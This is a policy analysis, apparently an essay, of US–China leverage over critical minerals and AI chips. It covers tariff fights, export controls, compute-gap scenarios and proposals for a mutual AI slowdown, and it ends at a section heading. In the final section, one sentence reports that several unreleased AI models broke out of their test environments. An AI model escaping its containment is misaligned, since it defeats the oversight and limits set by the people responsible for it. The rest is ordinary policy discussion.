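Rare earths are 17 metals that are fairly common in the ground but hard to separate from one another. China is strong in separating them and turning them into magnets. Carmakers, weapons manufacturers and robot builders need these magnets for compact, powerful motors. Small amounts of dysprosium and terbium, two of the scarcer rare earths, keep the magnets working at high temperatures.

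Gallium is mainly a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and much of the world's germanium is a by-product of zinc production. Companies can therefore increase gallium supply by adding extraction equipment to existing refineries rather than opening new mines. The United States, Australia and Japan are backing such a project in Western Australia, designed to produce about 100 tonnes a year, or roughly a tenth of world supply.

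The figures for gallium and graphite come from The Straits Times. The other shares are rounded estimates, and the replacement times are rough judgements.

| Chinese source of leverage | China's share | Harm from a full cutoff | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths and magnets | About 90 percent of refining and more than 90 percent of magnets | Car and weapons factories stop within weeks or months | Two to five years, longest for the scarcer metals |
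| Gallium | 99 percent of primary low-purity output | Shortages for radar, power electronics and LEDs | Two to three years |
| Germanium | About 60 percent | Shortages for fibre optics and infrared lenses | Two to three years |
| Antimony | About half of mining | Shortages for ammunition and flame retardants | Several years for new mines |
| Graphite | About 80 percent of natural graphite | Battery production slows | Several years |
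| Mature chips, the older and simpler kinds | About a third of world capacity | Car and appliance factories stop within weeks | One to three years |

A high market share can exaggerate the damage a cutoff would do. In 2024, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, roughly a hundredth of one percent of its annual output. China banned exports of both metals, and of antimony, to the United States in December 2024. American industry kept running, partly because antimony continued to arrive through Thailand and Mexico. Such a ban could still seriously hurt particular weapons or electronics companies, but the minerals that give Beijing real power over the wider American economy are the rare earths.

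China can also hurt foreign companies by refusing to buy from them. Esposito and Sergi report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year. Estimates of China's share of ASML's revenue range from a fifth to nearly a third, probably because they cover different periods or count different sales. Losing those customers would leave the companies less to spend on research. But Nvidia loses much less than $50 billion when AI companies elsewhere will buy every advanced chip that TSMC can make, because it can sell them the same chips.

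### The 2025 confrontation

In 2025, each government used its strongest economic weapons against the other. President Trump had already added 20 percentage points to tariffs on Chinese goods, and on 2 April he announced another 34. Two days later, China matched the new tariff and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within about a week, the added tariffs had reached 145 percent on the American side and 125 percent on the Chinese side, high enough to stop most trade. The two governments met in Geneva in May and cut the added tariffs to 30 and 10 percent for 90 days.

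The licensing rules stayed in place after Geneva, and Chinese officials were slow to issue licences. Ford closed its Chicago factory for a week in May because it was short of magnets. Washington accused Beijing of breaking the Geneva deal and restricted sales of chip-design software, aircraft-engine technology and ethane, a gas that Chinese plastics makers buy almost entirely from the United States. Each side used its restrictions as leverage in London in June, where China agreed to speed up the licences and the United States then lifted its new restrictions.

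The second round began in late September, when the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted company. According to CSIS, American pressure linked to this rule was part of the reason the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China retaliated against Nexperia, and the resulting shortages shut Honda factories in Mexico.

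On 9 October, China announced much wider controls. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many goods containing as little as 0.1 percent by value of certain Chinese rare earths. Officials would review applications case by case when the materials were for the most advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. The measure resembled the American practice of claiming authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff and controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November.

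Neither threat took full effect, because Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

| China | United States |
|---|---|
| Suspended the October controls for a year | Suspended the ownership rule for a year |
| Suspended the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony soon afterwards | Halved one of the 2025 tariffs, from 20 to 10 percent |
| Agreed to buy American soybeans | Dropped the threatened 100 percent tariff |
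| Kept the April licensing system | Kept its main controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools |

The Straits Times concludes that China's controls helped make Washington back down. USCC's *U.S.-China Economic and Trade Relations (Year in Review)*, from the commission that advises Congress on China, observes that American limits on advanced chips became something to bargain with in the trade talks. By the end of the year, this had started to weaken the limits. In December, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a better chip than any Chinese company makes. Burnham (2025) argues in *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* that the United States was abandoning "its winning hand" for fear of a trade dispute, and that China had emerged as its peer. Fear was probably not the only motive, since Trump also advertised the US government's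 25 percent share of the sales.

The 2025 record is better evidence about small demands than large ones. Pressure twice led a government to withdraw or suspend a measure that was only weeks or months old. It did not make China give up the April licensing system or the United States abandon its older chip controls. A demand to slow an entire AI programme would be far larger than anything either side won.

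### The November 2026 extension

The truce also rested on an unwritten bargain, which Stan (2026) describes in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* as an understanding that Washington would hold off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. Both sides had complaints. American officials said magnets were arriving too slowly, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued new chip rules. Overseas data centres now need American approval to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power, and exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Chinese companies can still rent capacity inside the United States.

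China could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony expire on 27 November. Instead, the Commerce Ministry announced on 24 November that it would extend the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that a separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force.

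Several motives could explain the decision. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and has reason to want calm relations abroad. Huang also favours selling advanced chips to China, and Trump had just supported his return as head of Nvidia. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called this "a huge victory" for the Chinese because it showed that Trump believes in exporting technology to them. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that Beijing's response would depend on how much the rules hurt Chinese companies.

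China failed to deter Washington in this episode, because the risk of losing minerals did not stop the United States from issuing the rules. But that does not show that Beijing has given up the threat. The new suspension lasts only two months, compared with a year for the first, so China can soon reconsider after seeing how strictly the United States enforces its rules. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing still had a "re-escalation switch" if the next American step went further. Beijing may also be saving its rare-earth controls, which would do much more damage, for a larger dispute.

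### Leverage that depends on allies

The United States makes no advanced lithography machines and relies on Taiwan and South Korea for most of its advanced chips and memory. Its power over these foreign suppliers comes partly from persuasion and partly from the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can threaten to cut off those parts if ASML sells to a forbidden customer.

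Lawmakers in both parties think the allies have moved too slowly. American toolmakers may not service advanced machines in China's restricted chip factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would close that gap. The April version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would work in four steps:

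1. Within 90 days, American officials list the tools that China cannot make in comparable quality and volume, and the Chinese factories that produce advanced chips.
2. Diplomats ask allied governments to restrict sales of those tools to all of China, generally refuse sales of any controlled equipment to the listed factories, and require licences for servicing.
3. After 240 days, with one possible extension of 60 days, the officials report which allies have complied.
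4. If any have not, the United States applies its own rules to their companies' exports. These could cover any foreign product that contains controlled American parts, however few.

Congressional negotiators have since put the bill into the annual defence act. A South Korean newspaper report, 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), describes the text they published on 8 December. It names ASML's immersion DUV machines, gives the Commerce Department 150 days to write the rules, and extends American controls to countries that do not follow suit. It exempts factories in China that foreign companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix already own. A former White House official said its limits on equipment were weaker than the original bill's. Both houses still have to pass the act, and the president has to sign it.

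The Dutch government calls the bill's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). Its trade minister planned talks in Washington to try to block the bill, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). CSIS adds that Dutch and Japanese law makes it hard to control goods that no existing international agreement covers, and that China might retaliate against the Netherlands. Still, the Netherlands has already limited some DUV sales, and in June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led chip alliance, Martindale's *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (2026) reports.

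ChinaTalk cites a cautionary example from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered the European subsidiaries of American companies to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and Reagan dropped the order within months. ChinaTalk expects a milder reaction this time because the dispute threatens a few companies' profits rather than a country's energy supply, and because negotiations have continued for years.

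The allies' cooperation matters because even a small alternative supplier weakens an embargo. Suppose Chinese chipmakers get 1 percent of their lithography at home and the rest abroad. Under the cost formula in Clayton and colleagues' model, with the same moderate substitution as before, a complete foreign embargo makes lithography effectively ten times as expensive. If a country that supplies 10 percent of the chipmakers' total refuses to join, the cost only triples. The real numbers would differ from those in this example.

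Experts disagree about how quickly a ban on servicing would work. Some told ChinaTalk that all the affected machines would stop within a year without engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron. But most of those engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts are a bigger problem for China. Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply replacement lasers for DUV machines, and unauthorised suppliers copy other parts, but nobody knows whether enough of these replacements would work. According to ChinaTalk, advanced chipmaking in China might end for some years if the lithography machines failed.

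The law has a drawback for a mutual slowdown, because it would stop a president from offering China access to the controlled tools as a reward. ChinaTalk sees an advantage in that restriction, because American negotiators could refuse concessions by telling China that Congress doesn't allow them. The House version would expire after five years, but that may be too late to matter for AI.

### Which chokepoint is harder to replace

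Burnham's view of China as a peer fits the events of 2025, when each side could hurt the other enough to make it back down, but it is less useful for judging how long that balance will last. Gallium is probably easier to replace than lithography, although foreigners depend on China for about 99 percent of their gallium and China depends on foreigners for about 99 percent of its lithography. Companies outside China already know how to extract gallium, and a guaranteed price could persuade them to do it. A lithography machine combines lasers, mirrors and control systems from hundreds of specialised suppliers, and ASML took about two decades to turn EUV from a research project into a commercial product.

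The available forecasts also suggest that the chip chokepoint should outlast the mineral one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the Busan truce that China could use rare earths as leverage for another 12 to 24 months at most. That was probably optimistic, because a large American magnet plant with government backing is not due to start until 2028, and the scarcer metals may take longer. On chips, Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype EUV machine and hoped to make working chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Mass production would take longer.

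A chip embargo also takes effect more slowly than a cutoff of magnets, which carmakers can run out of within weeks. Suppose a country's compute would normally double every year. If an embargo stopped all new supply, the country's existing chips would keep running. It would have half the compute it had expected after one year, and a quarter of it after two years. In a short confrontation, Beijing could therefore visibly hurt American voters before a chip embargo had much effect on Chinese AI.

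Each side is also giving the other a reason to find substitutes. Since December 2025, Beijing has required chip factories in China to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic makers, although it has granted foreign owners temporary waivers. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter limits would only make Chinese toolmakers move faster. ASML profits from sales to China, but the incentive he describes is real. The United States is responding to Chinese pressure in the same way by supporting magnet plants.

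China has the stronger position over several weeks, but the advantage shifts to the United States and its allies over several years. That long-term advantage is not decisive, because the United States needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to cooperate for longer than American factories can manage without Chinese magnets.

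## Slowing China by withholding chips

Since October 2022, the United States has used its position in the chip supply chain to hold back Chinese AI. Its chip controls are a form of denial, so they can leave China with less compute but give it no reason to slow down. Supporters now also see the controls as a way to give American developers a long enough lead to slow down safely.

### How the controls work

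The Commerce Department sets its limits mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A chip usually works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same whichever length the manufacturer quotes.

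The 2022 rules stopped sales to China of chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, which had the H100's processor but slower connections to other chips. In October 2023, the department dropped the connection test and added limits on performance relative to chip area, which ended sales of the H800.

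Nvidia then designed the H20. It has only about 15 percent of the H100's processing power, so it is poorly suited to training large models, but its memory is faster than the H100's. Fast memory helps most with inference, which means running a finished model for users. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written in July 2025, describes inference as arguably a more pressing bottleneck for China than training, because Beijing wants to spread AI through the whole economy.

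| Nvidia chip | TPP | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Barred since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.4 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Legal until April 2025, then allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Allowed under licence after a decision in December 2025 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8.0 | Barred |

Besides the TPP rules, which limit the chips China can buy, separate controls on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory limit what it can make itself. Washington has been much more willing to bargain over finished chips than over the machines.

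### From a fixed limit to a negotiable one

Rhodium Group calls the Biden administration's approach "freeze-in-place". The administration kept a fixed ceiling on the chips China could buy, even as Chinese chips improved, so that the gap between those chips and the best American ones would widen with every new American generation. The alternative is a "sliding scale", which lets Nvidia sell China better chips as Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, catches up.

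The Biden administration's last big step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It would have extended chip licensing to most of the world, with few limits on close allies and caps on many other countries. It would also have covered the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some advanced models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

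The Trump administration changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip twice in four months. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the chip to China required a licence, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to "get Chinese developers addicted to the American AI stack". In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. In December, Trump approved sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power, in return for a 25 percent share. H200 shipments had halted by late November 2026.

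The rule of 16 November 2026, by contrast, tightened the controls. The older controls covered the shipment of chips, so a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips in a third country. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

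That limit is low, equal to about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, and a little over a third of the 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that take on Chinese customers after buying their chips also need a licence, and those already serving such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights.

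The legal basis for controlling rented compute is still in question. Morrison Foerster describes the government's position on the legality of earlier rentals as contestable. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives has passed a bill to put remote access under the export-control law. The bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access.

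### Megaspeed and the problem of enforcement

The new rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented computing power to Chinese customers and is suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. The government says the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, the main American export blacklist, until 23 November 2026, seventeen months later.

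Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, cites reports that the department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted it, and stalled the blacklisting for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it to act. Trump suggested another reason, that Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If Trump is right, fear of Chinese retaliation weakened enforcement of existing rules as well as discouraging new ones. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule.

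Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and has since returned. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia's chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat at the hearing, blamed the government as well as the company, asking "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

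RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already found that officials repeatedly took months to close gaps after warnings, and called their record "too little, too late". Companies can react much faster once they fear punishment. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, cites reports that within three weeks of the rule, Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had suspended loans for data centres there with Chinese tenants.

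### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese developers buy foreign chips legally, obtain them illegally, rent them abroad or use chips made in China. Nobody has a complete count of the chips from any of these sources.

China bought much of its early computing capacity legally. DeepSeek alarmed American investors in January 2025 with models it had built on Nvidia chips that China could no longer legally buy. Those chips still work, but they become outdated within a few years.

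Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Their estimate from public trade statistics is much smaller, at least $11 billion in 2026, which would buy about 220,000 chips if an eight-chip server costs $400,000. The two estimates can both be right because the trade figures cover a single year and leave out some sales.

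The gap between Chinese and Taiwanese trade figures is weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks. China reports importing 75 times as much Taiwanese server equipment, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. But China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The high average price of the machines is better evidence that many contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis also relies on private data that outsiders cannot check. Huang's testimony has settled whether smuggling happens, but its size remains uncertain.

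Renting is probably a larger source of China's advanced compute than smuggling. The Institute for Progress expects it to supply more than four times as much by the end of 2027.

Leading Chinese developers have described a real shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American developers could devote enormous amounts of compute to research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. A developer that is behind has an incentive to blame a shortage, but these complaints also embarrass a government that wants to show it doesn't depend on American chips.

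Besides the controls, Chan blames limited capital, especially at start-ups. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, while Alibaba plans to spend an average of about $18 billion a year. Even in an open market, Alibaba would have bought far fewer chips than Microsoft. The controls may also contribute to the shortage of capital, since investors have less reason to fund a data centre that cannot get the best chips.

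### What Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 AI chips, according to American officials, to more than 700,000. Much of the difference came from processor parts that TSMC had made for two Chinese firms secretly acting for Huawei. Rhodium Group says this supply made it hard to tell how many advanced chips China could produce by itself. The higher estimate is poor evidence of self-reliance because it depended partly on Taiwanese parts.

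For comparison, Rhodium Group reported that Nvidia had shipped more than 3.6 million Blackwell chips by July 2025. Nvidia often counted the two halves of a Blackwell separately, so the number of complete chips may have been closer to 1.8 million. Each complete chip does nearly three times as many calculations per second as Huawei's best chip of that year, the Ascend 910C, so even 700,000 Ascends would have matched only about 240,000 Blackwells. If the estimate of 1.5 gigawatts is right, smuggled Nvidia chips have given China more compute than all the chips Huawei made in 2025.

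Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that DeepSeek intends to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. By Huawei's published specifications, each chip performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 4,500 trillion for an Nvidia B200. The site would have the computing power of about 36,000 B200s, while the largest American sites hold hundreds of thousands of comparable chips.

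The national target in Hart's headline, 9,800 exaflops, is also smaller than it sounds. If China's industry ministry is counting 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, the target equals about 4.4 million B200s. At its 2025 rate, Nvidia would make that many in a year or two. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Hart reports planned investment of $532 billion over five years, and Udinmwen (2026), in *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out*, describes a $295 billion network of data centres running mostly on Chinese chips. The two sums may overlap.

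Production is the harder problem, because SMIC has no EUV machines and Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China stockpiled before the controls took effect. Switching to Huawei's chips also takes developers extra work, because most AI software runs on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is less mature. Huawei has been working on a translator that would let CUDA programs run on its Ascend chips, much as it once made its phones run Android apps while it built its own operating system.

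### Two scenarios for the compute gap

Rhodium Group has estimated how looser and stricter American policies would affect the compute gap. It measures the gap by dividing the compute installed in the United States by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute.

In the first scenario, Trump takes a deal-based approach. Chinese companies may rent American compute from the large American cloud companies, but smuggling and all other rentals stop. In the second, the government strictly enforces limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In both scenarios, the outcome for 2030 depends on whether China manages to expand its own chip production. The percentages below restate each gap as China's compute as a share of America's.

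| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal-based | 7 times, the peak (14%) | 5 times (20%) | 3 times (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 (8%) | 17 times (6%) | 5 times (20%) |

If American compute is the same in both scenarios, strict enforcement leaves Chinese firms with about 40 percent less compute in 2027 than the deal-based approach. That is close to the combined share that the Institute for Progress expected from rented and smuggled chips, so the result does not depend only on one firm's assumptions.

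By 2030, China's own factories matter as much as American policy. Moving from strict to deal-based American rules adds Chinese compute equal to about 13 or 14 percent of the American total, and moving from slow to fast Chinese production adds about the same amount. Enforcement has a large effect over the next year or two, but its effect after that depends on the controls on chipmaking machines and how fast China can work around them.

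A fivefold gap in compute can also leave the US with different amounts of control. In the deal-based scenario, American companies own part of China's compute and could monitor how customers use it and switch it off. With strict enforcement, nearly all of it would be in China and outside American control.

Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely take a muddled path between the two, because fear of retaliation and shifts in who has influence inside the White House will keep it from committing to either. It warns that this path also has a downside, since Beijing will keep pursuing self-reliance whatever Washington does.

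### Whether the controls buy room to slow down

The strongest safety argument for the controls is that the United States can pace its own development only if China slows down too. Amodei holds this view. On this view, the controls must be strictly enforced, because every chip that reaches China shortens the time American developers can spend on safety. Anthropic has similarly argued that the main American task is "to avoid squandering our advantage".

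Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, tries to measure the room. Parrack, who works at the research organisation Forethought, puts the American advantage in compute at about nine to one. This is higher than Rhodium Group's current figure of about six, possibly because Rhodium counts what Chinese firms rent. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speed-up is much smaller than the compute advantage because some research steps have to wait for the results of others. In this estimate, speed grows roughly with the square root of compute:

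research speed advantage ≈ √(compute advantage)

An American developer with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart could therefore match that developer's speed using about 29 percent of its own compute, and use the rest for safety research, security or serving customers. If controls halved the Chinese developer's compute, the American developer would need only 14 percent to keep pace. If looser rules cut the American advantage to 1.5 times, it would need 67 percent, leaving only a third for other uses.

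Parrack proposes capping the compute that companies spend on research while still letting them deploy AI freely. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. On this reasoning, a country with far more compute does not need to stay months ahead in research to stay ahead in economic or military use of AI.

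The argument has weak points, several of which Parrack names. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies stay divided. If the largest American developer held a fifth of American compute, it would have only a 1.8-fold advantage over a pooled Chinese project. The square-root rule is also a rough guess about research that AI increasingly does by itself. Chip controls also do not stop theft. Parrack calls the American research lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy models or steal their weights, and leading developers are not on track to secure themselves against a determined state.

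Past experience supports only a modest version of the claim that withholding chips slows China. RAND concluded in 2025 that the controls had substantially slowed China, while explaining why Chinese models remained competitive. Controls can limit a country's whole AI industry more easily than any one training run. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s were a tiny part of China's stock, and a government could always find that many for a favoured developer. The shortage limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve.

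This helps explain why published Chinese models lag by only four to eight months despite a compute gap of six to nine times. More recent forecasts put the lag at up to nine months, which Ahmed attributes partly to the controls. This suggests that the shortage is starting to affect the best models too. Nobody can say how long the lag would have been without the controls.

### The self-reliance objection

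Huang and David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, and that selling China somewhat weaker American chips would keep it dependent. Chinese officials often make the first point, as do economists such as Clayton and colleagues, whose model predicts that countries will build substitutes for anything a rival might withhold.

The history partly supports the argument that chip controls push China towards self-reliance. China was already subsidising chipmakers before 2022, but Rhodium Group judges that the October 2022 controls "turbocharged" its drive to become self-reliant. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned in 2025 that China's investments could eventually create a supply chain beyond American control.

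The proposed remedy has much less support, because China did not respond in kind when the United States loosened its chip controls. After the H20 came back on sale, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. Energy-efficiency rules from 2024 already technically barred the chip from new data centres. Hart reports that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when licences exist. They lost access once and have good reason to expect to lose it again.

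A sliding scale can reward China for self-reliance. If Washington allows the sale of better chips to China whenever Huawei improves, Beijing's support for Huawei brings it both better Chinese chips and better American ones. Rhodium Group expected Chinese companies to use the reopened market to build up capacity while continuing to invest in Huawei.

Banning Nvidia's chips raises demand for Chinese ones, but as long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, the ban does not increase Huawei's output that year. The extra demand does bring in money and customers and give engineers practice with Huawei's software, which should help output later. Controls on chipmaking machines counter this by limiting how much new capacity the money can buy. The policy most likely to backfire would therefore ban finished chips while letting China buy the machines.

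Rhodium Group's figures allow a rough test of the objection that strict enforcement speeds up Chinese chip production. If strict enforcement is the reason production grows quickly instead of slowly, the US lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under deal-based rules with slow production. Until then, the lead would be larger under strict enforcement. On these numbers, even if the objection is completely right, strict controls would bring no benefit by 2030 but would do no harm.

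After 2030 the objection gets stronger, because China would have a larger industry that no foreign government could cut off. Which side is right therefore depends largely on timing. If recursive self-improvement gives someone a decisive lead within the next few years, a 12-fold gap in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens later. If AI improves gradually, as Huang expects, the United States could use up its leverage early and face an independent competitor for decades.

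### Revenue and influence

The lost revenue is real but probably the critics' weakest objection, because Nvidia can sell most of its advanced chips elsewhere. Makers of chipmaking machines have fewer alternative customers, so their complaint is stronger. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* argues that restrictions may buy time but cannot replace investment in talent, education and research. This is a reason to add that investment to export controls rather than to end the controls.

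The claim about influence confuses using American chips with using American models. Selling the hardware wins Nvidia a customer without making anyone choose an American model. Lutnick hoped that Chinese developers who relied on American chips would stay tied to American technology. But Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, observes that data centres built on American chips also give Chinese models a way to spread. A company in Brazil or Malaysia, for example, can rent American chips to run Qwen.

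Losing influence over other countries is a more serious concern. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Governments there may conclude that American supplies are unreliable, and CNAS warned in 2025 that such worries could increase demand for non-American compute. For now, Huawei has few chips to spare for them. The risk will grow if China's output does, so strict treatment of third countries could do more damage to American influence at about the time it stops working.

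### Whether the lead has made AI safer

So far, American developers have shown little sign of using the lead created by chip controls to be more careful. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that together delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, but these followed accidents and signs of danger. The slowdown also came just after Kimi K3 made the American lead look small, so a growing lead cannot explain it.

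The government has not linked the two either. BIS says the November rule is meant to protect national security and stop Chinese firms from getting around existing limits, while promoting American technology abroad. No American law requires developers to slow down as China falls further behind. Amodei has proposed legal speed limits, but for now companies can use any added lead to build stronger models faster.

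Chip controls on China do not widen the gaps between American companies, which are one another's closest rivals. The American lead over China will therefore give these companies time for safety work only if something also slows them all down together.

A lead built by withholding chips could also make a shared slowdown harder to negotiate, because in Roussel and colleagues' model a wider gap often makes the side that is behind less willing to pause. The United States would be offering China a pause that left it with a twelfth of America's compute, after spending years trying to hold it at that level.

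## Threatening trade to win a mutual slowdown

Chip controls give China no reason to slow down, because the United States applies them whatever China does. A threat that depends on what China does might give it one. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to use the threat of throttling trade to encourage a mutual deal. They wrote in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development and several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments.

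Throttling trade means cutting it back, which a government can do by degrees. The US could use the threat either to force China to accept second place or to press it to sign a deal that leaves neither country permanently behind. Beijing would have to concede much less under the second aim, which also fits the word "mutual" better. Either way, the argument depends on five premises. The list of premises is a reconstruction, not Goldstein and Salib's own.

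1. A mutual slowdown is worth having.
2. China would refuse one without pressure.
3. The threatened harm outweighs what China would gain by refusing.
4. Beijing believes that Washington will carry out the threat.
5. Beijing believes that the pressure will end if it complies.

### Whether a slowdown is worth having

An earlier essay, Goldstein and Salib's *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), compares the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish while the opponent starts ten miles away should run. If both start together and can agree to cancel the race, they should, because each has a large chance of dying. On this view, the closer the two countries are in AI development, the more each gains from a truce.

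Goldstein and Salib accept that in a race with "momentum", where each step ahead is worth more than the one before, a country that is already winning has reason to race harder. A lead of four to eight months puts the United States somewhere between that case and the footrace, so the footrace alone doesn't settle what Washington should want. The danger of losing control of AI strengthens the case for a truce, since it threatens the leading country as much as the one behind.

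The United States may be able to slow down for a few months without China's agreement, but a longer slowdown needs China. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect American pacing to hand China victory misjudge what Beijing can do. Some proposals, however, would last much longer than a few months. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a "verified slowdown" that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. No estimate of the American lead is close to that long.

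The larger problem is that the American government, which has plenty of leverage to negotiate a mutual slowdown, doesn't want one. In September, President Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers of AI, as Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues reported in *AI Safety* (2026), a collection of comments from CEPA, a Washington think tank. After Trump and Xi met that month, the economist Alicia García Herrero concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that neither government intended to slow down.

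### Whether China would refuse

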